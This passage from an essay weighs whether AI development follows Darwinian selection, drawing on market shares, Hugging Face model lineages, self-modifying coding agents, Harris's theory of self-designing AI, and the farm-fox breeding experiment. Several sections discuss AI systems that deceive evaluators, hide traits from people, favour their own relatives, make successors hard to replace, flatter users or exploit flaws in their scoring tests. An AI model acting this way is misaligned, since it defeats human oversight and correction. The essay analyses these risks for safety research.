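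The formula is only a rough guide, because companies do not reproduce at random and one AI product can outsell another by much more than 10 per cent. It still explains why luck averages out among thousands of competitors but not among three or four.

Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76 per cent in June 2025 to 53 per cent in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9 per cent to about 27. This made every trait that distinguishes Gemini from ChatGPT more common, including its turns of phrase. Yet two of the reported causes have little to do with how the models behave. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) attributes part of Gemini's growth to its place in Google's other products, and reports that more people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI announced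 a partnership with the US Department of Defense.

Under the Price equation, all of this counts as selection, because the covariance between fitness and any distinguishing trait is hardly ever zero. It doesn't meet the stricter condition in Hendrycks's appendix, that the trait must partly cause the difference in fitness. With only three large competitors that differ in hundreds of ways, nobody can tell from market shares alone which differences mattered.

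The objection therefore makes it harder to predict that AI will become selfish, but it gives no reason to expect AI to become safe, since accidents don't favour good traits over bad ones. In small animal populations, for example, mildly harmful mutations sometimes spread to every member by chance.

### Selection inside the laboratory

A count of released models leaves out the candidates that never reach the public. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had 1.7 million by the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing power that year went to research and training. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of products. A developer can therefore compare many recipes and checkpoints before it releases one model, which leaves plenty of room for selection.

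The Darwin Gödel Machine automates the process. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. An agent's success on the tests largely determines whether it produces offspring. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, so this is breeding and not blind selection. He is right, but the people who choose a test do not fully control what it rewards.

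Suppose a candidate's test score is its real quality plus an error, and the two vary equally and independently. On average, half of the winner's lead over the other candidates is then error. The best of 10 candidates typically scores 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 scores 2.5 above, so testing more candidates tends to increase both the winner's quality and its error. If part of the error comes from a tendency to please graders, the developer unintentionally selects for that tendency, which can happen in a single round and at a company with no competitors.

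Still, candidates within one company usually share most of their data and design, which limits how far they can differ. Developers can also examine the selected model for faults the test missed, and retrain it.

### The families on Hugging Face

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main reply to the objection is that selection can continue after a model is released. As Boudry quotes them, they think his critique "largely presumes centralized control", whereas anyone can cheaply copy and alter open-weight models and agent templates. Even if a company selects for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack.

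The largest study of such descendants is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Many records list a parent model, so the researchers could draw family trees. A child could be a fine-tune, a compressed copy, an adapter (a small trained add-on) or a merger of several parents. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Many families likewise have one popular ancestor and many childless descendants, though a few lineages are nearly 40 generations deep.

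To measure resemblance, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata (a short record of its licence, languages, task and so on) as its DNA. They looked only at fine-tunes and compared the words in pairs of records, giving rarer words more weight. As expected, members of a family resembled one another more than models picked at random did. But siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent.

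Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, with siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child changes a random tenth of its parent's traits, it shares 90 per cent of its traits with the parent but only about 81 per cent with a sibling, because the siblings change independently. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation on Hugging Face is fast and directed.

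Individual traits show this too. In 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child model had a different licence from its parent. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order, mostly from restrictive to permissive, so that 84 per cent of the changes moved forwards along it. Some developers seem to have loosened licences whose terms did not allow it. The listed task changed in 23 per cent of pairs, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single order. Models that listed many languages tended to have children that listed only English. Parents' documentation was about twice as long as their children's.

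Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect "environmental pressures", such as demand for products in English. But a trend in how children differ from their parents belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. To show selection, they would have had to find that models with permissive licences leave more descendants than models with restrictive ones, which they did not test. Their study establishes the large numbers, long descent and fast change that the objection says AI lacks, but not that selection causes the change.

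It also does not show how the models behave. Metadata is what a developer writes about a model, and a model could become much more deceptive than its parent without any change to its metadata. Some of the resemblance between siblings may also come from software that fills in the forms automatically. About 30 per cent of derivative models had documentation labelled as automatically generated.

Boudry replies to Müller and colleagues that many human selectors are still breeders. He also argues that a variety of breeders makes AI less likely to converge on one type, just as dog breeders have produced both poodles and greyhounds. The study does bear on this second argument, because it found that many developers working separately on Hugging Face changed licences and languages in the same direction. People who share a market and a set of tools can evidently converge without a common plan, at least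 on traits as simple as these.

### Borrowing between lineages

Family trees also leave out much of what passes between companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder takes the uneven results as support for the accusation. If the accusation is true, distillation can pass on some of a teacher model's abilities but not others.

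Borrowing between companies weakens selection among them, as Boudry and Friederich argue, but it also spreads traits faster. Suppose one of four equal companies has a trait that makes its models spread 50 per cent faster than the others'. Selection alone would take nine generations to raise the trait's share of the market from 25 to over 90 per cent. If the other three companies copy the trait at once, it reaches 100 per cent in one generation and no longer gives any company an advantage.

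Whether that is good for people depends on what companies copy. They can see which abilities sell and will copy those deliberately. Training a student model on a teacher model's answers may also pass on habits that nobody noticed, and these would spread without having helped anyone compete.

Borrowing also makes market shares overstate the number of independent lineages. If the companies with 20 and 10 per cent in the earlier example both distilled their models from the leader's, the independent shares would be 70 and 30 per cent, and the effective number would fall from 3.3 to 1.7.

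### The same flaw in every copy

AI is easier to steer when only a few companies develop it. A regulator can inspect five developers more thoroughly than five thousand, and a small group could more easily agree on limits. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update on its own after finding that it flattered people, but its decision to release the update had already exposed users everywhere to the flattery.

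Hendrycks points out that farmers plant several varieties of seed so that a single disease can't destroy the whole field. He uses the comparison to argue that a varied population of AI systems will be harder to dislodge. The same reasoning applies equally to the people who depend on those systems. Suppose each lineage has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that testers miss. If everyone uses one lineage, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone is affected. If people are divided equally among four lineages whose flaws are independent, the chance that everyone is affected falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance that somebody is affected rises to 34 per cent. The average share of people affected is 10 per cent either way.

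Several lineages are therefore better if users can escape a fault by switching models, as a hospital could if its AI system started giving bad advice and an unrelated one was available. But if a single bad model could do irreparable harm, one lineage is better, because each additional lineage is another chance for such a model to appear. People who fear that AI will evolve beyond human control are worried about this second kind of danger, so they have reason to welcome concentration, provided that the few developers are careful. In practice the lineages aren't independent, since developers use similar methods and borrow from one another, so the chance that all of them share a flaw is well above 1 in 10,000.

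### If open models catch up or agents diversify

The most capable models are currently closed, so their developers can correct or withdraw them. Open-weight models lag behind by an estimated four to ten months or so. Epoch AI's general index put the average gap at four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It isn't clear that the gap is closing. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyberattack skills in 2026, down from six to ten earlier. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that its general gap was slightly wider in 2026 than the three months reported in October 2025.

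If open models did catch up, anyone who downloaded one could start a new lineage at the frontier. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards. The developer could not recall the copies. Premise 2 of the objection would then fail for the most capable models, as it already does for models a few months older.

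The effective number might rise only slightly after such a change. Suppose that 30 open lineages, each with 1 per cent of users, replaced the two smaller companies in the earlier example. The number of lineages would jump from 4 to 32, but the effective number would rise only from 3.3 to about 4, because small shares add almost nothing once they are squared. The effective number is a good guide to how many people one flaw would reach, but a poor guide to the chance that some small lineage develops a dangerous trait, which depends on how many lineages there are and how much they vary.

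Training could meanwhile become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips, by computing power, at the end of 2025. If they continued to quadruple their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. Developers would then steer a few base models, but those models could have a growing number of descendants that nobody in particular steers.

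Agents could add many small branches to a lineage even if every base model stayed closed. Ten thousand businesses might each run their own agent template on a single company's model. These agents would be one lineage if counted by weights, and the developer could still retrain them all at once, but they would be a large population if counted by templates. They would share the traits that come from the weights, while traits that come from instructions and memories could vary and compete.

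As AI gains autonomy, the small number of generations will probably be the first part of the objection to stop being true. At stage 2, when AI designs its successors, the wait between versions could be shorter than seven weeks. A system that produced and tested a new version every hour would get through a thousand generations in six weeks, even if one company owned every chip it used.

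## Foresight in design compared with blind mutation

Engineers change an AI system because they expect the change to improve it, but genes do not mutate because a mutation would help. Boudry and Friederich regard this involvement of intelligent agents as the most important difference between AI development and paradigmatic Darwinian evolution. Their objection to Hendrycks runs roughly as follows:

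1. In nature, mutation doesn't aim at anything, so selection has to account for the fit between organisms and their surroundings.
2. The people who build AI aim at particular improvements and partly foresee what their changes will do.
3. So design accounts for much of what AI systems are like, and predictions drawn from wild animals do not carry over.

The weak point is the word "partly" in premise 2. An engineer can aim for a trait and miss it, or achieve it and accidentally change several others.

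### What "random" means

Biologists call mutations random because the chance that one occurs does not depend on whether it would be useful. Mutations still have causes, such as radiation and copying errors, and some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others. The stress of an antibiotic may make a bacterium mutate faster, but it does not direct those mutations towards resistance.

Undirected variation can still produce results in software. The AutoML-Zero system made random changes to short programs built from basic mathematical operations. It rediscovered some of the core ideas of machine learning, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*.

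The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used the term "guided variation" for a common process in human culture, in which a person inherits a practice, adjusts it by experience or judgement, and passes on the adjusted version. If every cook cuts the salt in a recipe by a tenth before teaching it to two apprentices, food becomes less salty even though all cooks have the same number of apprentices. This would happen even if all the recipes started out identical, whereas selection can change the recipes only if they differ.

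In fully designed variation, someone works out the new version from theory before building it. Most technology mixes design with trial. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aircraft, which were developed partly from explicit knowledge of aerodynamics and partly by trial and error. The cultural evolution researcher Alex Mesoudi argued in 2021 that new cultural variants are often directed in some way, and that evolutionary theory can still apply to culture when they are.

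Lamarckian inheritance, the inheritance of acquired traits, often accompanies guided variation but does not require foresight. *Instrumental succession* compares it with the pre-training of language models, because words and phrases become embedded in a model in proportion to how often people use them. But people also repeat mistakes and prejudices, and a model can acquire those as readily as knowledge. Developers can only partly filter the data for what is useful.

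### Making variants and choosing among them

People can exercise foresight when they make variants, when they choose among them, or at both points. The four combinations look like this:

| | Nobody with foresight chooses what reproduces | Someone with foresight chooses what reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| **Variants arise whether or not they are useful** | Wild animals, and the programs in Tierra | Crops that breeders pick from irradiated seeds |
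| **Variants arise because someone expects them to work** | An AI that redesigns itself and spreads to any machine it can hold | Commercial AI models |

Boudry and Friederich think foresight matters more in selecting variants than in producing them. Plant breeders who irradiate seeds don't know which mutations will result, but they get the crops they want by choosing which plants to keep. The lower left cell of the table covers the reverse case, in which an AI that redesigned itself with great foresight but spread wherever it could would give people no control over which traits prevailed.

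In the Price equation, foresight in making variants affects the transmission term, and foresight in choosing among them affects the covariance term. Suppose each change to a program raises or lowers its quality by one point, and random changes help only one time in ten. Untested offspring will then be 0.8 points worse than their parent on average. If someone makes ten offspring and keeps the best, the survivor will be about 0.3 points better than the parent on average, so selection has contributed about 1.1 points.

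If six in ten of an engineer's changes help, the untested offspring are on average 0.2 points better than their parent. The best of ten is almost a full point better, and selection contributes 0.8 of that. The engineer's foresight more than triples the rate of improvement and reduces the part that selection plays in it.

### Systems that propose and test their own changes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. It would never produce a bad variant, so it would need no selection. But such proofs are impossible in practice for realistic AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore described a system that tests its rewrites instead of proving them beneficial.

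The system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and the code that supplies its tools and working methods. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to make a new agent. The new agent enters the archive if it works and can still edit code.

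After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a task and picking the best. These improvements also worked with another language model. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both agents, the original solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5 per cent.

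Two comparison runs help separate the effects of design from those of selection. In one, the original agent proposed every change, and progress soon tapered off. Better agents evidently designed better changes, so foresight was improving during the main run. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version. It also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

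The AI proposed the variants, but people decided nearly everything else. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests, froze the underlying model's weights, and wrote the rule for picking parents, which the agents could not edit. They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits and found no harmful behaviour.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, divides the work in a similar way but evolves programs that solve a given problem, not the agent itself. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator that scores each result. Language models then alter the code, and the better programs become parents of the next batch. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) contrasts these alterations with "random character flips", because the model takes into account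 the parent program's logic and any expert advice from the user.

Some other systems give AI more of the work of producing variants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified in Gödel Agent, which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, and in the more recent Hyperagents. This gives the AI a larger role in variation, but not necessarily any control over the test used to judge its changes.

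### How much designers foresee

The results from the Darwin Gödel Machine show the limits of foresight even in a narrow task. Each parent used the records to propose a feature that was likely to help, yet performance fell twice in the lineage that produced the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56. Different implementations of the same feature also led to very different scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an obviously useful addition, such as a tool for running tests, might confuse an agent that works with a different setup.

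Deliberate design does not always beat trial and error. Boudry quotes a rule attributed to the chemist Leslie Orgel, "Evolution is cleverer than you are," and accepts that evolutionary methods often do better on problems with too many combinations to search systematically.

Engineers know still less about the side effects of their changes. Variation directed at one trait can be undirected with respect to another. Retraining a model to write better code may also make it more or less honest, and the engineer may not know which. OpenAI updated GPT-4o to please users, and the update also made the model flatter them. The objection from foresight is therefore strong for abilities that developers try to improve but weak for traits they have not considered.

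Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems are largely opaque to their makers and often produce unexpected results, but they answer that breeders have always worked this way. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about the molecular basis of inheritance, and their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous. In their view, such ignorance makes accidents more likely but does not make selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

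The potato example supports that conclusion only for faults that somebody notices. A breeder can make up for poor foresight by no longer planting potatoes that make people ill, and a developer can do so by retraining a model after seeing what is wrong with it. Müller and colleagues argue that correcting faults in hindsight will become harder, because people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a fault that appears once in a million uses has about a 1 per cent chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but will appear about 100 times in 100 million uses.

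The designer may also be an AI, whose reasons for a change people do not fully understand. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026), a neuroscientist at University College London, writes that AI already plays a substantial and increasing role in designing its successors. For the paper itself, he used ChatGPT to suggest ideas, write code and help with the proofs, then checked and edited the results.

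### A one-way tree of designs

Harris's theory covers cases where AI designs its successors while people allocate computing power, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine and as expected at stage 2. He begins with a theorem from biology, by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which guarantees that mean fitness never falls if there is no mutation. It rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. In the earlier example, where half of the models had fitness 1 and half 1.5, mean fitness would rise from 1.25 to 1.30.

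Mutation removes this guarantee. If an organism has three offspring, of which only 30 per cent escape a crippling mutation, its lineage shrinks by a tenth each generation. The lineage of a rival that averages only 1.2 offspring, 90 per cent of them healthy, grows by 8 per cent. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the rival occupies a low but broad region of the fitness landscape where mutations do little damage. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

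Biological mutations are mostly small and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance between mutation and selection. Harris doesn't expect such a balance for AI, because an AI could design a successor that has little in common with it. There are also far too many possible programs for chance to lead back to an earlier one. The number of programs that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. He therefore represents AI evolution as a tree that starts from one program and branches forever, never returning to an earlier program.

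The population on this tree changes according to the rule

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m, if it produces a successor at all, produces program n. The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing power that people allocate to m's descendants. People set the fitnesses, but the probabilities depend only on what each program does when it runs. Harris deliberately attributes no intentions to the programs.

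This rule does not ensure that fitness rises. If every program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls towards zero. Each generation contains only one program, so selection cannot act, and the transmission term accounts for the whole decline. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design inferior successors, but a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

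### The lineage exponent

What decides long-run success in Harris's model is the performance of a program's whole line of descent. If one unit of program n has Zₙ(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

This is the long-run growth factor per generation. It equals the geometric mean, over the generations, of the average fitness of the program's descendants.

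Two hypothetical programs start in equal numbers. Program A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. Program B has fitness 1, and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's descendants outnumber B's by three to one. By the fourth generation, B's descendants outnumber A's, and by the tenth they do so by nearly thirteen to one. B's lineage dominates in the long run because its lineage exponent is 1.5, while A's is 1.

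A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already takes account of the descendant's branch. It can easily have a lower one. Harris shows that any lineage whose exponent falls below that of the first program eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population. (In some trees growth fluctuates so wildly that the limit does not exist, and he works with upper and lower bounds instead.)

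One of his examples shows how severe this winnowing can be. The first program has fitness 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The change in fitness is 0.5 at the first step and halves at each step after that. The first program's fitter successor has fitness 1.5 and descendants that can approach 2, while the less fit one has fitness 0.5 and descendants that can never exceed 1. In this tree, the population share of any lineage that takes even one step down eventually shrinks toward zero.

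Real design spaces can be more forgiving, as the two setbacks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage showed. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to allow for such cases. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides its search by measuring how productive a whole clade is, that is, an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure resembles a lineage exponent, although a working system has to estimate it from a limited number of descendants.

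### When fitness reaches its maximum

Harris looks for extra conditions that would make fitness rise. The weaker one, "η-preservation", requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. If f\* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach, the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness cannot fall below η × f\*. If f\* is 2 and η is 0.1, that floor is only 0.2, and mean fitness may oscillate forever.

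The stronger condition, "η-locking", requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness is bounded, η-locking makes the population's mean fitness converge to f\*, with almost every program's fitness close to f\*.

The proof compares growth rates. With a fitness limit of 2, a locking probability of one in ten, and a threshold of 1.9, some locked copies with fitness above 1.9 will eventually appear, and they multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.9 lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so the unlocked remainder multiplies by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8. The locked group grows faster than both, so its share approaches 100 per cent. The same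 argument works for any threshold below 2.

The theorem describes a limit but not how long a population takes to approach it. If the locked copies multiply by 1.95 each generation and everything else by 1.9, the ratio between them takes about 27 generations to double. At OpenAI's recent pace of one version every seven weeks, that is more than three and a half years. A population near the limit will also have largely stopped evolving, because nearly all of its programs will only copy themselves.

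The bound on fitness also matters, because without it a very fit new program can repeatedly outgrow all earlier locked copies, even if most of its own successors are useless. In one of Harris's constructions, 10 per cent of each new program's offspring are locked copies, 1 per cent are even fitter successors, and the other 89 per cent have zero fitness. Mean fitness grows without limit, but at any late date almost nine in ten programs have zero fitness. People could avoid this by capping the computing power that any program's descendants receive.

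High fitness benefits people only if it comes with usefulness. Harris proves that if a program's expected usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with its fitness, average usefulness settles at the level expected at maximum fitness, which could be low. If a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, even a tiny remaining fraction of bad programs may outweigh the usefulness of the rest.

### When deception adds to fitness

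Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving the people who evaluate the program. He assumes the two parts add together and programs pass them on independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, both parts reach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3, only programs with the maximum of both reach a fitness of 1.8. Starting from equal numbers, these fully deceptive programs would outnumber equally capable honest ones by about six to one after ten generations.

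The result follows almost directly from the assumption that deception increases a program's fitness. If evaluators reliably catch deceptive programs and give them less computing power, honest programs have the advantage under the same mathematics. Boudry argues that this is what happens now, because companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models. Harris adds that, under the original assumption, honest programs become less common even if they are as capable as any others, because they give up the extra fitness that deception brings.

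He suggests removing the incentive by basing reproduction on objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He acknowledges that programs could still exploit faults in a test, but selection would no longer specifically favour the ability to fool people.

Such a scheme would have to cope with a problem seen in AlphaEvolve. The system cannot alter its evaluation function, yet *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that it sometimes finds programs that get a high score by exploiting flaws in the function, for example by returning an unexpected type of data. Automated tests also don't discourage bad traits that they don't measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment over generations. Harris's proposal is most convincing for narrow tasks whose answers a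 computer can check. It is harder to apply to a general assistant, because tact and honesty are difficult to score without human judgement.

Harris makes clear that the model also omits a good deal. His programs do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to one another, and neither they nor the people allocating computing power adapt to each other's behaviour. The programs cannot merge or reuse parts of earlier systems, although developers do both. Harris also assumes that the programs' total usefulness is the sum of their individual contributions.

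The programs also cannot adjust their designs to the current state of the population, which excludes an important kind of foresight. An AI that understood how people would judge its successors could design them to pass, for example by leaving out a trait that would alarm people. Variation in Harris's model is directed, in that each program produces some successors and not others, but the model does not assume that any program can predict what its designs will lead to.

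### Less Darwinian and faster

Boudry and Friederich conclude that directed variation makes AI evolution less Darwinian than biological evolution. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps, so selection explains less in AI. Also starting from directed variation, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that AI evolution will be faster than biological evolution. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming".

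AI systems can pass on what they have learned, and developers can merge models or transfer small trained add-ons between them, as The Brighter Side of News explains. A language model can also draw on enormous libraries of public code. It might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that performs them, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*.

The two conclusions are compatible. In the earlier arithmetic, the engineer's foresight raised the rate of improvement from 0.3 points to almost 1 while reducing selection's contribution from 1.1 to 0.8. How much foresight helps in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their agents' proposals with random edits, but random edits to ordinary code nearly always break it, so the advantage of informed proposals is probably very large.

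The main disagreement is about what the faster process will produce. As long as people set the tests and can see the results, a faster process mostly gives them more of what they asked for, along with side effects they have less time to notice. Boudry and Friederich extend this optimism to advanced AI, which they think could plan its own evolution.

That argument works best for a single AI with no rivals. Where there are several, each may plan its own successors carefully while nobody plans the population as a whole. For example, one of two equally capable AI designers might make its successors useful, while the other makes them both useful and hard to replace. If the second line's computing power grows by 10 per cent relative to the first's in each generation, it will be about 2.6 times as large after ten generations. This requires no random mutation, and the people or systems allocating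 the computing power need not have wanted models that are hard to replace. Selection acts on the designers' aims, and foresight makes each designer better at pursuing its own.

At stage 2, people can still counteract this by changing the test, as Harris recommends. At stage 3, they would depend on AI systems to apply the test, and those systems might favour their own relatives or allies. An AI that copied itself without supervision at stage 4 would belong in the lower left cell of the table. It could design its successors with more foresight than any human engineer, but the versions that spread would be those best at obtaining and keeping machines.

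## Domestication as a model of human selection of AI

However new AI systems come about, people have so far made nearly all the decisions about which ones to run, copy and build on, much as breeders decide which dogs will have puppies. Hendrycks compares dangerous AI agents to an invasive species. Boudry and Friederich think present AI has more in common with domesticated species such as dogs, cattle and wheat, and that Hendrycks's prediction fails because he overlooks this difference.

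### Three kinds of selection

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders before turning to nature. In methodical selection, a breeder has a goal, such as a pigeon with a fuller tail, and mates the birds that come closest to it. In unconscious selection, people keep their best animals without trying to change the breed. Darwin's example was a man who breeds from his best pointers and, over generations, alters the breed without intending to. Darwin contrasted both with natural selection, in which nobody chooses. In a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, he wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while nature selects for the good of the organism.

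Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* reports that societies trying to establish species in new countries used this criterion in the second half of the nineteenth century. A population can meet it only in part. Many biologists regard cats as only partly domesticated because most house cats choose their own mates.

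Biologists also use other definitions. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) count a population as domesticated if it lives alongside people or generally relies on surroundings that people have modified. This could include sewer rats, whose breeding nobody controls. Control of reproduction is the more useful test in a dispute about whether people can control AI.

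### From Lewontin's conditions to selfishness

The argument from domestication has five steps:

1. Breeding meets Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary in temperament, pass some of it on and leave unequal numbers of puppies.
2. The conditions leave open who or what does the selecting, and the traits that spread depend on the selector. People have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.
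3. Blind selection usually favours selfishness, because an animal that protects itself and gathers resources nearly always leaves more offspring.
4. People control the reproduction of AI, and they mostly want it to be obedient and harmless.
5. So the fact that AI meets Lewontin's conditions is no reason to expect it to become selfish.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He first shows that AI undergoes selection in a minimal sense that includes breeding. He then predicts that AI will be selfish because natural selection tends to produce selfishness, which is true of blind selection. The same reasoning would imply that spaniels, which humans bred, are ruthless. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance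 in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but they think it is decisive for which traits spread.

They are right about that inference. But Hendrycks also reaches his conclusion another way, by arguing that competition forces people to choose the traits that blind selection would have favoured. This argument doesn't rely on any ambiguity. It contradicts step 4, so the dispute is about what people actually choose and how free they are to choose it.

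Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge exceptions to step 4. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI systems to kill. Such systems would be both domesticated and dangerous.

Another objection is that an intelligent AI might work out what people are selecting for and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception could build up over generations without designers stopping it. They also argue that an AI that hides its selfishness in order to be copied must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. This second reply works against the claim that selection created the selfishness, but not if training on human writing supplied some of it beforehand, as Drexler thinks it could.

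Their whole argument holds only if humans control AI, since they share Hendrycks's fear of feral AI. They also can't rule out that someone would deliberately make AI systems compete for survival. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined an army doing this to breed the ultimate soldier. In his walled "Robotic Park", millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners get to reproduce.

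### The farm foxes

In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known test of how far breeding can change an animal's behaviour. Working in Siberia, he suspected that selecting animals for friendliness alone would also produce the floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats that many domestic species share. He started with 30 male silver foxes and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia (Trut 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*).

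An experimenter offered each fox pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Foxes that fled or bit went into the lowest class, those that put up with handling into the middle one, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into the top one. By the sixth generation, some foxes were whimpering for attention and licking people as dogs do, and the researchers added an "elite" class for them. In later years, the researchers let only 4 or 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that any change would come from inheritance.

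Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* gives the share of elite foxes in the sixth generation, and Trut gives the later figures.

| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
| 6th | 2% |
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows why the change was so quick. The improvement in one generation (R) equals the parents' advantage over the average (S) multiplied by the share of variation that offspring inherit (h²). If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females together average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Trut's group attributed about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to genes. If offspring inherit all of that, average tameness should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, which is very fast for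 evolution.

The formula also shows that breeding achieves nothing without inherited variation. Lord and colleagues traced the experiment's founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late 1800s, so the foxes were not wild, contrary to the usual story and *Scientific American*'s title. A promoter of the fur trade sent 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. These Canadian foxes were unusually friendly, and Belyaev picked exceptionally calm foxes from among their descendants, so he was mostly making an existing trait more common. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and he gave up.

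Lord and colleagues also dispute that selection for tameness produced the other traits. White patches and floppy ears had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Patches were more common in the tame foxes than in unselected ones (12 per cent against 1), but both populations were small enough that chance could explain the difference. Nobody had shown that the tamest foxes were the most likely to have patches. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* later found that the skulls of unselected farm foxes were more like those of the tame line than those of wild foxes, though its samples were small.

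None of this undermines the main result, that people can successfully breed for docility. Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes' social development differs from that of unselected foxes and that the difference is heritable. The founders' history even makes the experiment a better model for AI. A language model learns from human writing that contains both helpfulness and treachery, so its developers, like Belyaev, can select for a trait without waiting for it to appear. Selection can also favor unwanted traits that are already present.

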